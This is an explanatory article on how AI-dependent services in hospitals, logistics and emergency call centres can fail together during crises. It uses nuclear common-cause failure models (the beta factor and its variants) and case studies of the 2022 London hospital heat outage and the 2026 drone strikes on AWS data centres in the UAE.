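# Correlated failure of AI-dependent services in crises

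## How AI-dependent services can fail together

An AI-dependent service is one that cannot maintain its normal capacity or quality if its AI component stops working or makes errors. Hospitals, freight firms and emergency call centres run more and more of these services, and many of them rent the AI and the computers it runs on from a fairly small group of cloud companies, software suppliers and model developers. Failures are correlated when they occur together more often than they would if they were independent. Shared suppliers are one reason to expect correlated failures, and shared weather is another. A heat wave, for example, fills ambulances and hospital beds at the same time as it strains the power grid and the cooling of data centres.

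Much of the best evidence on correlated failures comes from ordinary IT. It is relevant to AI because AI services run on the same power grids, networks and clouds.

### Where AI sits in the three sectors

The most detailed figures are for American hospitals. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analysed 2,203 hospitals' answers to a 2025 American Hospital Association survey and estimated that 81% used AI. The most common use, at 73%, was ambient documentation, in which software records the conversation between clinician and patient and drafts the clinical note. Seventy per cent used models that predict how an inpatient's condition will develop, including models that warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Fifty-five per cent used AI to help interpret medical images, for instance to move a scan with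 a suspected bleed to the top of the radiologist's queue.

Other counts are lower. Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* (2026) covers a survey of 120 health systems in which 59% used at least one AI application in 2025 and 75% in 2026. Adoption rises here too, but its exact level is uncertain, and neither figure measures how many wards or clinicians use the tools.

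For correlated failure, whether services share a supplier matters more than how many have adopted AI. Richwine and colleagues found that among hospitals with generative AI, 85% used models from third parties, 61% used models from the developer of their electronic health record (the hospital's central patient database), and 29% had developed some themselves. According to TechTarget's *Two-thirds of Epic hospitals have adopted ambient AI tools*, 42.4% of more than 6,500 US hospitals used Epic, the market leader in health records, and 62.6% of those had adopted ambient AI by June 2025. That is roughly 1,700 hospitals using ambient tools alongside one company's record system. Use can also be concentrated in one supplier where adoption is low. *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of 1,003 British general practitioners in August 2025, found that only 14% used an AI scribe, but 86% of those users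 had Heidi Health.

None of this proves dependence, since a doctor whose AI scribe fails can still type notes. But the clinic may fall behind schedule if managers have booked more patients into the time the scribe saved. In the British survey, 80% of users reported spending less time on documentation, and clinics would have to find that time again if the scribes failed.

Logistics firms use AI to forecast which goods each depot will need, plan routes, and direct robots and people inside warehouses. Amazon announced in July 2025 that it had deployed its millionth warehouse robot and had built an AI model, DeepFleet, to coordinate the fleet and improve its travel time by 10%. Losing that 10% can disrupt a firm that has planned its shifts and delivery promises around the faster fleet. Failures in the three uses also take effect at different speeds. Drivers can follow yesterday's route plan for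 a day, and a bad forecast leads to empty shelves days later, but a warehouse where robots carry the shelves to workers can stop within minutes of losing its control software.

Emergency call centres are at an earlier stage. *Survey* (Carey, 2026) reports that 42% of American 911 centres are "using, piloting or evaluating" AI, based on a survey of 740 people who work in emergency communications. That figure combines centres that use AI on live calls with centres that have only looked at a product. Among centres that had already adopted AI, one in four used it for real-time transcription, 19% used it for translation, and 10% were piloting automated triage or virtual assistants, according to Built In's *What the Future of Human-AI Collaboration Looks Like for Emergency Response*. Fairfax County in Virginia is adding transcription and translation, according to NTIA, the US government's telecommunications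 agency. *ICYMI* (2025), which announces a survey by NENA, the 911 professionals' association, and the vendor Carbyne, describes rising outage rates in the underlying systems alongside growing openness to AI.

Beekman (2026) reported in *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* that software from the Danish company Corti had monitored Seattle's 911 medical calls for more than two years without callers' knowledge, and helped dispatchers decide who did not need a rapid response. Some of those callers reach a nurse line in Texas instead of getting an ambulance. The fire department's medical director credited the software's prompts, in use since December 2023, with an increase in calls sent to that line, though GeekWire notes that the size of the increase is disputed.

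Seoul's 119 emergency number has 720 lines, and when they are full, callers go on hold. An AI callbot, on trial since March 2025, can then take up to 240 of the waiting calls, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI to Handle 119 Emergency Calls Without Waiting*. The callbot sorts calls by urgency and looks for duplicate reports from the same area, which can be an early sign of a large disaster (Smart City Korea, 2025). The city's reserve capacity, equal to a third of its regular lines, therefore depends on an AI system whose load is heaviest in a disaster.

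South Korea's National Fire Agency plans a system that would use data from drones and other equipment to estimate the path of a fire and recommend which crews and equipment to send, according to Yoon's *South Korea to set up AI-assisted fire response system* (2026). The agency and a consortium around the telecoms company KT have also begun to design a single AI- and cloud-based 119 system to unify the regional ones, according to OECD's *South Korea Plans AI-Based National Emergency Response System* (2026). One national system would make it easier for a quiet region to help an overwhelmed one, but it would also allow a single fault to affect many more regions.

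### One emergency call, layer by layer

Suppose a woman calls emergency services during a heat wave because her father has collapsed. A cloud-based AI model transcribes the call, ranks its urgency and suggests a response to the dispatcher.

The first dependency is local power. The dispatcher's screens run on mains electricity, usually backed up by a battery and a diesel generator, but the mobile mast that carries the call may have batteries for only a few hours. The audio then leaves the building over a network link. A careful centre buys links from two companies, but sometimes both cables run through the same trench, and the centre learns this only after an accident.

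Before any server processes the audio, an identity service must confirm that the request comes from an authorised account. This step is easy to overlook because its work is invisible. If it fails, the dispatcher's software cannot use the servers, even if they are all working, and the backup may well depend on the same login.

The request now reaches a cloud region, a cluster of data centres that a cloud company runs in one part of a country. Providers divide each region into availability zones, separate sites designed to fail independently. Customers who have arranged for it can fail over, or switch work from a failed system to a backup. The servers at each site need cooling because chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. If the chillers stop on a hot day, operators may have only minutes before they must shut servers down to prevent damage.

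The model provider may be yet another company. It can run out of computing capacity even when every data center is working, limit the number of requests from each customer, or change the model overnight.

The dispatcher comes last, and either acts on the suggested rank or overrules it. If the screen stays blank, the dispatcher goes back to asking questions from a printed protocol. This fallback, the way a service continues without its AI component, works about as well as the staff have practised it. The dispatcher also has to notice when the ranking is wrong, which gets harder after months of correct rankings.

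If each of the six technical layers (power, network, identity, region, cooling, model) is available 99.9% of the time, each is down for just under nine hours a year. If the layers fail independently, the whole chain is available 0.999⁶ ≈ 99.4% of the time and is down for about 52 hours a year. Correlation between the layers would shorten that total, since their outages would overlap. Correlation does harm when it makes a service and its backup, or services that need each other, fail at the same time.

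A hospital's sepsis alert and a freight firm's route planner rely on much the same layers of technology, possibly in the same buildings. In *SoK*, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) call the full stack the AI supply chain, and also include training data, model weights, software libraries and update channels. They warn that compromising it can expose otherwise independent organisations to the same fault. Maps of physical infrastructure, such as power lines and pipes, may not show these connections.

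### Four ways in which failures become correlated

If two services are each down for 44 hours a year and fail independently, both will be down at once for about 13 minutes a year. If they always fail together, that overlap will be the full 44 hours. Real pairs of services fall between these extremes, and four mechanisms can increase the overlap.

A common-cause failure occurs when two or more components fail close together in time from a shared cause. The Iberian blackout of April 2025 is an example, though it was not an AI failure. The peninsula lost power for ten hours, with severe effects on healthcare and education, according to Carnegie Endowment's *We Now Know What Caused the AWS Outage* (2025). Backups help only if the same cause does not disable them too. Reliability engineers express that risk as the beta factor, the share of a component's failures whose cause also disables its backups.

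A cascade is a failure that spreads because one component depends on another or takes over its load. If the nurse line in Texas went down, Seattle's own crews would have to handle the callers the city now sends there. Load can move very fast. In September 2024, an ordinary IT fault stopped Seoul's 119 emergency line from taking calls for about 45 minutes, and the city told residents to call 112, the police number, instead, The Asia Business Daily reported. The failure would have cascaded if those calls had then overwhelmed the police line.

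A surge in demand can make services fail together even if nothing breaks. Emergency calls on the Korean island of Jeju peaked at 1,068 an hour as Typhoon Chaba approached in 2016, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Jeju Fire Department Builds 'Report Record Management System'*. Demand on that scale exhausts reserves that several services share, and each service may have counted the whole reserve as its own. Generator fuel is one such reserve, and a cloud company's spare processors are another if all its customers' backup plans rely on them in the same hour.

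The fourth mechanism, a shared model error, involves no outage. If an update caused the dominant AI scribe among British general practitioners to mistranscribe one drug name, the same mistake would enter the notes of many practices. Crises make such errors more likely because they cause distribution shift, in which a model's inputs move away from the data it was trained on. For example, callers may shout over wind, or patients may arrive with an illness that is rare in the training data.

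### Why failing together does not prove a cascade

When two services go down in the same hour, it is often a coincidence rather than one causing the other to fail. If a region has 200 independent services, each available 99.5% of the time, then on average one is down at any given moment, and two or more are down about 26% of the time.

When more services fail together than chance would explain, a common cause can produce the overlap as easily as a cascade, in which one failure triggers another. The October 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), again an ordinary IT failure, involved both. It disrupted thousands of services, including Zoom and Ticketmaster, according to Carnegie Endowment. Those two failed because they both relied on AWS, not because one brought down the other. Inside AWS, however, there was a cascade. According to Amazon, a software fault wiped the network address of a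 database service, and the system that starts new servers then failed because it depended on that database.

Amazon could establish this because its engineers knew how the two systems were linked and had logs showing the order of events. An outsider who sees only two outages on a status page has neither. The best additional evidence is that similar services without the link stayed up.

The remedy depends on whether two services share a dependency or one relies on the other. Two services that need the same chiller will both stop when it fails, even if the connection between them has been cut. Moving one service to another city achieves little if it still sends every request through the other.

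### What average uptime leaves out

Suppliers usually express reliability as availability, the percentage of a month or year in which the service was up. A year has 8,760 hours, so 99.5% availability over a year allows 0.005 × 8,760 ≈ 44 hours of outage, which could fall at any time in that year.

Suppose a city has 50 hours of real crisis in a year. If the outages fall at random, the service is down for about 15 minutes of those 50 hours. If the heat or storm behind the crisis also causes a fifth of the outage time, the service is down for nearly 9 of the 50 hours, and its availability in the crisis is about 82%. In the worst case all 44 hours fall inside the crisis and availability there is 12%. The annual figure is 99.5% each time. What a planner needs is the probability that the service is down given that there is a crisis:

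P(down | crisis) = P(down) × P(crisis | down) / P(crisis)

The uptime percentage gives only the first factor on the right. Crises are rare, so the denominator is tiny, and even a modest tendency for outages to happen during crises makes the result large.

Averaging availability over hours also gives a quiet night the same weight as a typhoon. An emergency line whose only outage in a year was a 45-minute failure like Seoul's would be available 99.99% of the time. At the call rate Jeju recorded in 2016, a line would receive about 800 calls in 45 minutes.

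Cloud contracts' definitions of downtime commonly exclude outages from causes beyond the provider's reasonable control, which can include a regional blackout. A model that responds quickly but returns a wrong ranking still counts as available.

Electricity planners had the same problem with wind and solar farms, whose yearly output is a poor predictor of how much power they supply on a still winter evening. Planners rate these farms by capacity credit, the amount of always-available capacity that would be equally useful.

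## Common-cause failure analysis

A nuclear plant relies on equipment that stands idle for most of the year but must start when something else goes wrong. Plants therefore install two, three or four copies of their most important pumps, valves and diesel generators. If the copies fail independently, the probability of losing all of them is the product of their failure probabilities, which shrinks quickly as copies are added. In March 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama burned cables that served several safety systems at once, showing that this calculation can understate the risk. Zio (2025) gives the fire as an example of a common-cause failure and the 2003 blackout in north-eastern North America as an example of a cascade, and calls modelling such dependent failures "still a critical issue".

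### The beta factor

The Reactor Safety Study, a large American assessment of reactor accidents published in 1975, used a rule of thumb called the "square root method" in selected cases, according to *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (1988), a guide for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The method estimated the probability of joint failure without using data on real joint failures. It took the geometric mean of a lower bound, the probability that all copies fail if their failures are independent, and an upper bound, the probability that a single copy fails. For two copies that each fail with probability 0.01, the bounds are 0.0001 and 0.01, and the estimate is 0.001.

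In the same year the reliability engineer Karl Fleming proposed a model that analysts could fit to such records. The beta factor, β, splits a component's total failure probability Q into a part that it shares with its backups and a part of its own:

common part = βQ

independent part = (1 − β)Q

Take two data centres that can each run the same service, and suppose each fails with probability Q = 0.01. If they are independent, both fail with probability 0.01² = 0.0001. With β = 0.1, the result is

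P(both fail) = βQ + [(1 − β)Q]² = 0.001 + 0.009² ≈ 0.00108

The probability that both sites fail is about eleven times higher than it would be if they failed independently, and the common cause accounts for more than 90% of it. Adding a third site lowers this probability only to 0.001 + 0.009³ ≈ 0.0010, whereas three independent sites would all fail with a probability of one in a million.

Analysts can estimate β by counting recorded failures. Suppose two diesel generators each failed nine times alone, and both failed together once. One of each generator's ten failures was shared, so β = 1/10.

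The model's main simplification is that every common-cause failure disables all the copies. NRC found that this gives reasonably accurate, slightly pessimistic results for up to three or four copies, and increasingly pessimistic ones beyond that. This simplification also makes the third data centre appear to add almost nothing.

### Shocks that hit only some of the copies

The statisticians Albert Marshall and Ingram Olkin had published a more general model in 1967. Components in their model fail when random shocks strike them, and every possible group of components has its own type of shock. Two sites, A and B, need three types: one that disables only A, one that disables only B, and one that disables both. If these arrive at rates λ₁, λ₂ and λ₁₂, the probability that A survives beyond time x and B beyond time y is

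P(A > x, B > y) = exp(−λ₁x − λ₂y − λ₁₂ max(x, y))

The last term uses the later of the two times because a common shock before then would disable at least one site too early. The probability that the first shock disables both sites is λ₁₂ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₁₂). The generators each fail separately nine times for every joint failure, so at their rates this probability is 1/19, or about 5%.

*Exogenous shock models* (2018) explains that Marshall and Olkin mainly wanted to extend the "lack of memory" of the exponential distribution to several components at once. Lack of memory means that a component's age does not affect its chance of failing in the next hour, which suits failures caused by lightning strikes better than those caused by wear.

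A full Marshall–Olkin model of d components has 2^d − 1 types of shock, so ten sites would need 1,023 rates, too many to estimate. Nuclear analysts usually reduce these to ten by assuming that all copies are alike, so that only the number of failed copies matters. The beta-factor model reduces them to two by allowing only shocks that hit a single copy or every copy.

The multiple Greek letter model extends the beta factor model to include causes that disable some copies but not all. Beta becomes the probability that the cause of a component's failure also disables at least one other copy. Gamma is the probability that the cause disables at least two others, given that it disables at least one, and further letters cover larger numbers of copies. For three data centres, the probability that a single cause disables all of them is βγQ. With β = 0.1, γ = 0.5 and Q = 0.01, this is 0.0005, half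 of what the beta factor model gives. The value of a third site therefore depends on whether the causes that disable the other two can also disable it, which a single beta cannot express.

The alpha-factor model, which Mosleh and Siu introduced in 1987, counts failure events instead of failed components. The parameter α₂ is the fraction of all failure events in which exactly two copies fail. The generators had 19 failure events, one of which disabled both, so α₂ = 1/19 ≈ 0.053, whereas β = 0.1. Confusing the two parameters would therefore cause an error of almost a factor of two. Alphas are easy to obtain from event reports, and *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment* (O'Connor and Mosleh) describes the model as one of the most widely adopted.

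Over two years from 1984, ten teams from eight countries analysed the same emergency feedwater system at the Grohnde plant in West Germany. The NRC concluded that the choice of common-cause model adds little uncertainty once analysts agree on how the system works and interpret the failure data consistently. Most of the uncertainty came from collecting and interpreting the data.

### From failure reports to defences

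The 1988 guide, NUREG/CR-4780, turned these models into a procedure. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Procedures for Conducting Common Cause Failure Analysis in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (1992) built on it, and the NRC issued updated guidance as NUREG/CR-5485 in 1998.

An analyst first works out which combinations of component failures would stop the system. The resulting model explicitly includes cascades and any dependencies the analyst already knows about. If two data centres use the same login service, for example, the model includes the login service as a separate component, and the analyst leaves its failures out of beta to avoid counting them twice. Beta covers the remaining shared causes.

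Next, the analyst groups components that could plausibly fail together. According to a later NRC report, NUREG/CR-5485 groups components by similarities such as the same mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. For a first pass, the 1988 guide suggests giving every group a beta of 0.1 and dropping the groups that contribute little to the risk.

For the groups that remain, the analyst lists root causes and coupling factors. A root cause is the reason a component fails, and a coupling factor is the reason the same cause affects other components. The second volume of the NRC guide sorts root causes into hardware faults, human errors, harsh conditions inside the plant and events outside it. It sorts coupling factors into functional, spatial and human ones. If heat disables two data centres, the heat is the root cause, and the coupling factor may be that they are in the same city or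 have the same cooling design. Two sites can also share a maintenance contractor who makes the same mistake at each, or software that receives the same update at the same time.

Distinguishing causes from couplings matters because breaking a coupling is often easier than eliminating a cause. An operator cannot stop heat waves or catch every bad update, but can put the backup in a different climate and update it a week after the primary system.

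The analyst then estimates the parameters from event records. Few plants have had enough joint failures of their own, so analysts use events from other plants and judge how each would have affected the plant they are studying. Suppose dirty fuel once stopped two of another plant's four generators. The analyst might judge that at a plant with two generators, the same fuel would have had a 70% chance of stopping both and a 30% chance of stopping only one. The analyst would then count the event as 0.7 of a double failure and 0.3 of a single one. Competent analysts can disagree about such judgements, which explains much of the spread in the Grohnde exercise.

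The last task is to choose defences, for which the list of causes is at least as useful as the final probability. Watson and Edwards (1979) studied failures in the nuclear, aviation and chemical industries and found that errors in design and maintenance were the predominant causes. A fire wall between two pumps doesn't protect them from a mistake in the manual that technicians use for both. Reducing shared causes can also be more effective than adding redundancy. For the two data centres with Q = 0.01, halving beta to 0.05 lowers the probability of losing both from 0.00108 to 0.00059, a reduction of 45%. In the beta-factor model, adding a third site with the same couplings instead makes the probability of losing all the sites only 7% lower.

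### Published beta values

The NRC published beta values for 13 types of component, based on 3,000 recorded events at American reactors. Some of these events were only potential failures. The table gives a selection of the beta values.

| Component | Recorded events | Actual common-cause failures | Beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service water pumps | 203 | 2 | 0.03 |
| Diesel generators | 674 | 13 | 0.05 |
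| Motor-operated valves | 947 | 25 | 0.08 |
| Chillers | 33 | 2 | 0.11 |
| Fans | 59 | 3 | 0.13 |
| Reactor trip breakers | 72 | 8 | 0.19 |
| Relief valves, boiling water reactors | 172 | 7 | 0.22 |
| All 13 types | 3,000 | 78 | 0.10 (average) |

Data centres also depend on diesel generators, chillers and fans, so these rows have some direct relevance. However, the data come from reactors of the 1970s and 1980s, and the value for chillers is based on only two actual common-cause failures in 654 reactor-years. The NRC later built a larger database from plants' failure reports and published new parameter estimates from it.

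The betas range from 0.03 to 0.22, a factor of about seven, which is narrow by the standards of reliability data. According to the guide, beta varies much less between kinds of component than the total failure probability does, and this is one of the main reasons engineers use beta so widely.

### Two services under the same stress

Components can also fail together without any single event that disables both. Suppose crises such as heat waves fill 1% of all hours, about 88 hours a year. Each of two components is down for 20% of the time in a crisis and for 0.1% of the time otherwise. Within the crisis, and within normal hours, they fail independently. The average unavailability of each is

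0.01 × 0.2 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00299

so each has an availability of 99.7%. A planner who knew only this average would multiply it by itself and conclude that both are down for 0.0000089 of the time, less than five minutes a year. The correct calculation treats the two kinds of hour separately:

P(both down) = 0.01 × 0.2² + 0.99 × 0.001² ≈ 0.00040

That is three and a half hours a year, and more than 99% of it falls in crisis hours. It is about 45 times the planner's figure, which is too low because the planner averaged before multiplying.

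Physically separating the two components would not help if the same heat reached both. It would help to lower the 20%, for example with larger chillers or a backup somewhere with different weather. Reducing failures in normal hours would barely change the chance of both failing together.

Two components under the same crisis stress can also fail from a shared cause. If each were down for 20% of crisis hours, and half of that downtime came from causes that disabled both, they would be down together for 0.5 × 0.2 + (0.5 × 0.2)² = 11% of crisis hours, instead of the 4% expected if they failed independently during the crisis.

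### How well the method transfers to AI services

Engineers already apply beta factors to programmable control systems. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, derives the value from a checklist that includes physical separation and diversity of design. But a factory's control computer usually runs fixed software that its owner has tested, whereas a hospital that rents an AI service knows much less about the software it is running.

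The most obvious obstacle is scarce data. The NRC concluded that a single plant did not have enough common-cause events for reliable estimates, so analysts had to pool data from the whole industry. They could do this because American reactor operators must report significant failures to the regulator. Someone outside an AI company has only status pages and occasional post-mortems, which mostly cover outages that customers noticed. When a site fails and its backup takes over smoothly, the public may never hear about it, in which case an estimate of beta based on public outages will be too high. The nuclear data had a milder form of the same bias, since plants under-reported independent failures.

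Statistical methods can improve estimates from small samples. A review for Canada's nuclear regulator, the CNSC, adopts an empirical Bayes method, which uses data from many plants to stabilize the estimate for a plant with few events. Applying this method to AI services would require comparable records from many operators, which the cloud companies that hold them would have to share.

AI services also change much faster than reactors. Most of the events in the NRC table date from 1972 to 1981, and pooling them made sense because a diesel generator at the end of that decade worked much like one at the start. An AI provider may replace its model or its traffic-routing software several times a year, and each change can add or remove a shared cause of failure. Buildings, power lines and cooling systems change more slowly, so an analyst can use records from ordinary data centres to estimate beta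 for heat or power failures, while treating beta for software failures as much more uncertain.

For some software faults, beta is close to 1. Two copies of the same model given the same input tend to make the same mistake, however far apart their servers are. Buying a different product as the backup should help, but perhaps less than expected, since even programs that teams wrote independently have failed on the same inputs.

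Analysts must also decide when a model that makes mistakes counts as failed. The NRC guide calls a component degraded if it performs worse than it should but still meets its success criterion, and requires analysts to specify that criterion. A pump has an obvious one, such as a minimum flow. For an AI system that ranks emergency calls, analysts have to decide how many urgent calls it may rank too low before it counts as failed.

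Hidden suppliers make it hard to form common-cause groups. In its work on reactors, the NRC found that uncertainty in this step could lead to an overestimate of the potential for common-cause failure. A hospital is more likely to underestimate it. It might buy AI scribes from two vendors and treat them as independent, without knowing that both send their audio to the same model in the same cloud region. The hospital would then use a beta of zero for an outage of that region, when the correct value is 1.

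Beta differs by hazard, which is perhaps the most serious difficulty for crisis planning. Suppose 80% of a site's failures are local hardware faults that never affect the backup, 10% come from heat, and 10% come from faulty updates. Half of the heat failures and half of the update failures also disable the backup. The overall beta is 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1, but during a heat wave the relevant value is the beta for heat failures, which is 0.5. Moving the backup to a cooler region could lower the overall beta to 0.05 but would not reduce the risk from updates. Heat can cause such joint failures, as when hot weather in July 2022 disabled both data centres of a London hospital trust.

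Nuclear analysts have run into the same limitation. O'Connor and Mosleh extended the alpha-factor model to take account of causes, and *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, 2026) examines an approach that builds failure causes into the parameters. Separate estimates for each cause rest on fewer events, so this is a poor choice where data are already scarce. A simpler practice may be more useful to operators of AI services. When the NRC assesses a deficiency that could have affected all copies of a component, it adjusts the probability of common-cause failure accordingly. In the same way, an operator whose main site has just crashed after an update should assume that a backup with the same update is much less reliable than its average beta suggests.

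All this makes any beta for an AI service a rough guess, but leaving common causes out of the calculation sets beta to zero, which is almost certainly a worse guess. For two data centres with Q = 0.01, the lowest and highest betas in the NRC table give a probability of losing both of about 0.0004 and 0.0023. A guess of β = 0.1 gives 0.00108, which is within a factor of three of either end. Assuming independence gives 0.0001, which is too low by a factor of 4 to 23. If AI services have higher betas than pumps and valves, which seems likely for their software, the error from assuming independence is even larger. The 1988 guide likewise gave the relief valves of pressurised water reactors a beta of 0.07 rather than zero, although its records contained no common-cause failure of those valves.

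A rough estimate of beta is good enough for only some decisions. The NRC accepted generic values as a coarse first screen but strongly discouraged using them instead of examining the events. A guess of 0.1 is enough to show that adding a third site with the same software and power supply is probably poor value, but not to prove that an emergency call centre meets a reliability target of 0.001.

One alternative is to set a minimum failure probability for redundant systems. A 1984 risk study for the Sizewell reactor in Britain used cutoff probabilities, which limit how reliable a redundant system may appear on paper, instead of modeling common causes. This approach requires no data on joint failures, but an operator gets no credit for removing a shared cause. Calculating with several values of β avoids this problem. A hospital could compare its backup options at β = 0.03, 0.1 and 0.5, and if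 the same option comes out best each time, it can choose without a more precise estimate of β.

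## Backup sites lost to one event: London in 2022 and the Gulf in 2026

Guy's and St Thomas' is a National Health Service trust that runs several large hospitals in London. In 2022 it had two main data centres, one at each of the hospitals in its name, and each served as the other's backup. Both failed on the afternoon of 19 July, the hottest day Britain had ever recorded. In 2026, drones hit two of the three availability zones that AWS ran in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The London systems were ordinary hospital IT, not AI. Most of the services that failed in the Gulf were not AI either, though some were.

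### Two hospital data centres in a heat wave

In its review of the incident, Guy's and St Thomas' (2023) counted 371 IT systems that depended on the two sites, including patient records, prescribing and test ordering. Software copied snapshots of the servers between the sites in near real time, and a second system made a backup every night. If one site stopped, staff would restart its work at the other. This was a sensible defence against a burst pipe or a broken server, but the sites were less than two miles apart, so the same weather could affect both.

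Data centre cooling tends to cut out in hot weather, when it is most needed. An air conditioner moves heat from the server room to a condenser outside, where fans blow air over hot coils. The hotter the outside air, the less heat the coils lose and the higher the pressure inside them. At a set pressure, a switch shuts the unit down to protect it. The remaining units then have to take over its load, which can shut them down too.

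Both sites had known cooling weaknesses. At St Thomas', the condensers stood in a covered area where they drew in some of their own hot exhaust. After a unit tripped in the summer of 2018, the maintenance firm Secure IT recommended moving them. The trust instead widened the openings for exhaust air and installed a large extractor. It later used the space it had considered for the condensers for its Covid response. The cooling units at Guy's dated from 2006, and Secure IT put their design limit at an outside temperature of 32°C, though they could run above it for short periods. According to Computer Weekly's *Guy’s and St Thomas’ NHS Trust warned in 2018 about datacentre cooling*, the trust received an internal request in March 2022 for £195,000 to replace them and had not approved it by July.

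The trust had once listed overheating at St Thomas' in its IT risk register with a score of 20 out of 25. It cut the score to 10 after the improvements, and in January 2020 it closed the entry and merged it with others. The trust had some reason to do this, because both sites had come through days of 36°C to 38°C without trouble since the improvements. The trust's auditors later checked the main risk registers of several other NHS organisations and found none that listed extreme heat or a loss of air conditioning.

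The heat was also expected. By 5 July, the media were reporting that temperatures could reach 40°C. On 15 July the Met Office, Britain's weather service, issued its first red warning for exceptional heat, and a manager at the trust emailed colleagues asking them to monitor both data centres and be ready to hose down the condensers at St Thomas'. The manager did not mention hosing at Guy's, which had no history of heat problems. On 18 July London reached 37°C and both sites again kept running.

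The next day went as follows.

| Time | Guy's | St Thomas' |
|---|---|---|
| 11:29 | First high-temperature alert, at 26°C | |
| 12:05 | | Sensor near the condensers shows rising temperatures |
| 12:18 | First cooling unit shuts down; a cluster of 17 trips over 40 minutes follows | |
| 13:30 | | Staff try to hose the condensers but struggle to connect the hose |
| 13:34 | Staff begin a controlled shutdown of equipment | |
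| 14:10 | An engineer starts cooling the condensers; the room is at 45°C | |
| 14:16 | Room reaches 50.3°C | Room peaks at 36.2°C |
| 14:22 | | Reports of numerous disk failures |
| 17:20 | Temperature back to normal | Temperature back to normal |

Guy's overheated because its cooling failed, but staff had shut down much of the equipment in time, and the site was running again by 09:15 the next morning. St Thomas' did far worse, although its cooling never stopped completely and the room stayed below the equipment's limit of 40°C. Each of its storage arrays had 20 to 22 disks and could survive the loss of only two. More disks failed that afternoon and evening, and others failed while engineers tried to rebuild the arrays. The trust suspects a combination of heat, very dry air and ageing disks, but could not determine how much each contributed.

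Heat was probably a common cause of the failures, though the weakness was different at each site. Staff had begun moving work from Guy's to St Thomas', which might have overloaded the disks and made the episode a cascade, but the trust's investigation found no evidence that the transfer contributed.

### Six weeks without normal systems

The damage from one hot afternoon at St Thomas' caused weeks of disruption. The trust identified 750 affected servers, 145 of them physically damaged, and its replacement storage took about four weeks to arrive. The simultaneous failure left some of the backup software in a conflicted state, so engineers had to extract and copy files by hand. At first they could not open the documents explaining how to recover the systems and in what order, because these were on the failed storage. Most clinical systems were working again by the end of August, and the trust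 closed the incident on 21 September.

The trust also lost much of its ability to tell people what was happening. The intranet and pop-up alerts stopped working, the telephones were disrupted, and some staff first heard about the outage from the press or social media. The heat that weakened both data centres also weakened the paper fallback, because the trust had asked non-clinical staff to work from home and fewer people were on site to help when the hospitals switched to paper.

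In the last two weeks of July, the trust received 64% of its usual referrals, carried out 68% of its usual diagnostic tests and admitted 71% of its usual elective surgical patients. Outpatient appointments fell less, to 84% of the usual number. Other hospitals took some of its vascular, cardiac and transplant emergencies.

Recorded harm to patients was low. By the end of September, staff had linked 166 incidents to the outage and classed 145 as harmless and 20 as low harm. The one case of moderate harm was a pancreas transplant that surgeons had to cancel because staff could not have monitored the patient's blood results quickly enough afterwards. The patient later had a successful transplant, but the donated pancreas went unused. Reviewers investigated two deaths and found no connection to the outage. These findings were provisional in January 2023. Staff also reported fewer incidents than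 usual during the outage, so minor harm may be undercounted. Severe harm was less likely to be missed, because the reviewers were also examining deaths and a sample of unplanned admissions to critical care.

The trust spent £1.4 million on unplanned technology services. This figure excludes the cost of delayed treatment and about £1 million of storage equipment that the manufacturer provided free.

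On 4 August, while the recovery was still under way, a ransomware attack hit Advanced, a software supplier to the NHS. The trust lost two more record systems, used mainly by its community services, and did not get them back until early December. The attack was unrelated to the heat, but the two problems overlapped because the first took so long to fix.

If the hospitals had been using AI, much of it would have stopped too. A sepsis model can't generate alerts without access to patient records, and an AI scribe needs a network and somewhere to file its notes. Renting the AI from a cloud company would not necessarily have helped, since Google and Oracle also had outages in London that day, though the trust's lasted by far the longest. AI servers also tend to produce more heat per rack than ordinary ones, which leaves less time to react when cooling fails. At Guy's, the temperature reached 50°C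 about two hours after the first cooling failure. However, a company that trains models and serves hospitals from the same building could pause the training to reduce the heat.

Newer cooling equipment would also help. The engineering firm Arup, which the trust hired after the incident, expects chillers from before 2010 to start failing at an outside temperature of 35°C and to stop working above 40°C. Newer ones should run normally up to 40°C and fail above 45°C. By 2050, London is likely to exceed 40°C about once every three years, so a data centre with old chillers could lose its cooling several times in its life.

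### Two of three availability zones

Availability zones, each with its own power and cooling, are a more ambitious version of the hospitals' setup. AWS keeps the zones of a region within 100 km of one another, close enough for its storage service to save data in several zones almost at once. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) explains that the zones back each other up against localised failures, such as a fire or power cut, but customers are responsible for their own remote backups.

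The first of the three zones in AWS's UAE region lost power on 1 March 2026, according to the company's public incident log, *Elevated API issues and Launch Failures* (2026). AWS initially called this a "localized power issue". A few hours later it reported "objects that struck the data center, creating sparks and fire". Firefighters had shut off both the mains supply and the backup generators.

For the next 17 hours, the design mostly worked. The storage service, S3, kept working normally, and AWS redirected most traffic to the other two zones. AWS said that customers who already ran their applications in several zones were unaffected. But commands for managing network addresses often failed, and AWS warned of longer waits for new servers because so many customers were moving into the remaining zones.

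Early on 2 March, AWS reported trouble in a zone of its Bahrain region, and three minutes later in a second UAE zone. It soon confirmed that drones had hit two facilities in the UAE directly and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain, as Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) also reported. Iran was retaliating for US and Israeli strikes. According to The Stack, this appears to have been the first military attack on a data centre of one of the largest cloud companies.

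No drone had hit the third UAE zone, and servers already running there generally kept working. But AWS designs its storage service, S3, to survive the loss of one zone, and it had lost two. Customers had trouble saving and retrieving data anywhere in the region. AWS's database service, DynamoDB, was also failing, and many other services depend on it or on S3. Customers could not start new servers even in the undamaged zone, and the web console they would have used to respond was also disrupted.

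Spare capacity would have been a problem even without these dependencies. Suppose a region with three zones has to carry a load of 100 units, and its operator wants it to survive the loss of any one zone. Each zone then needs a capacity of 50. If two are lost, the third can carry only half the load.

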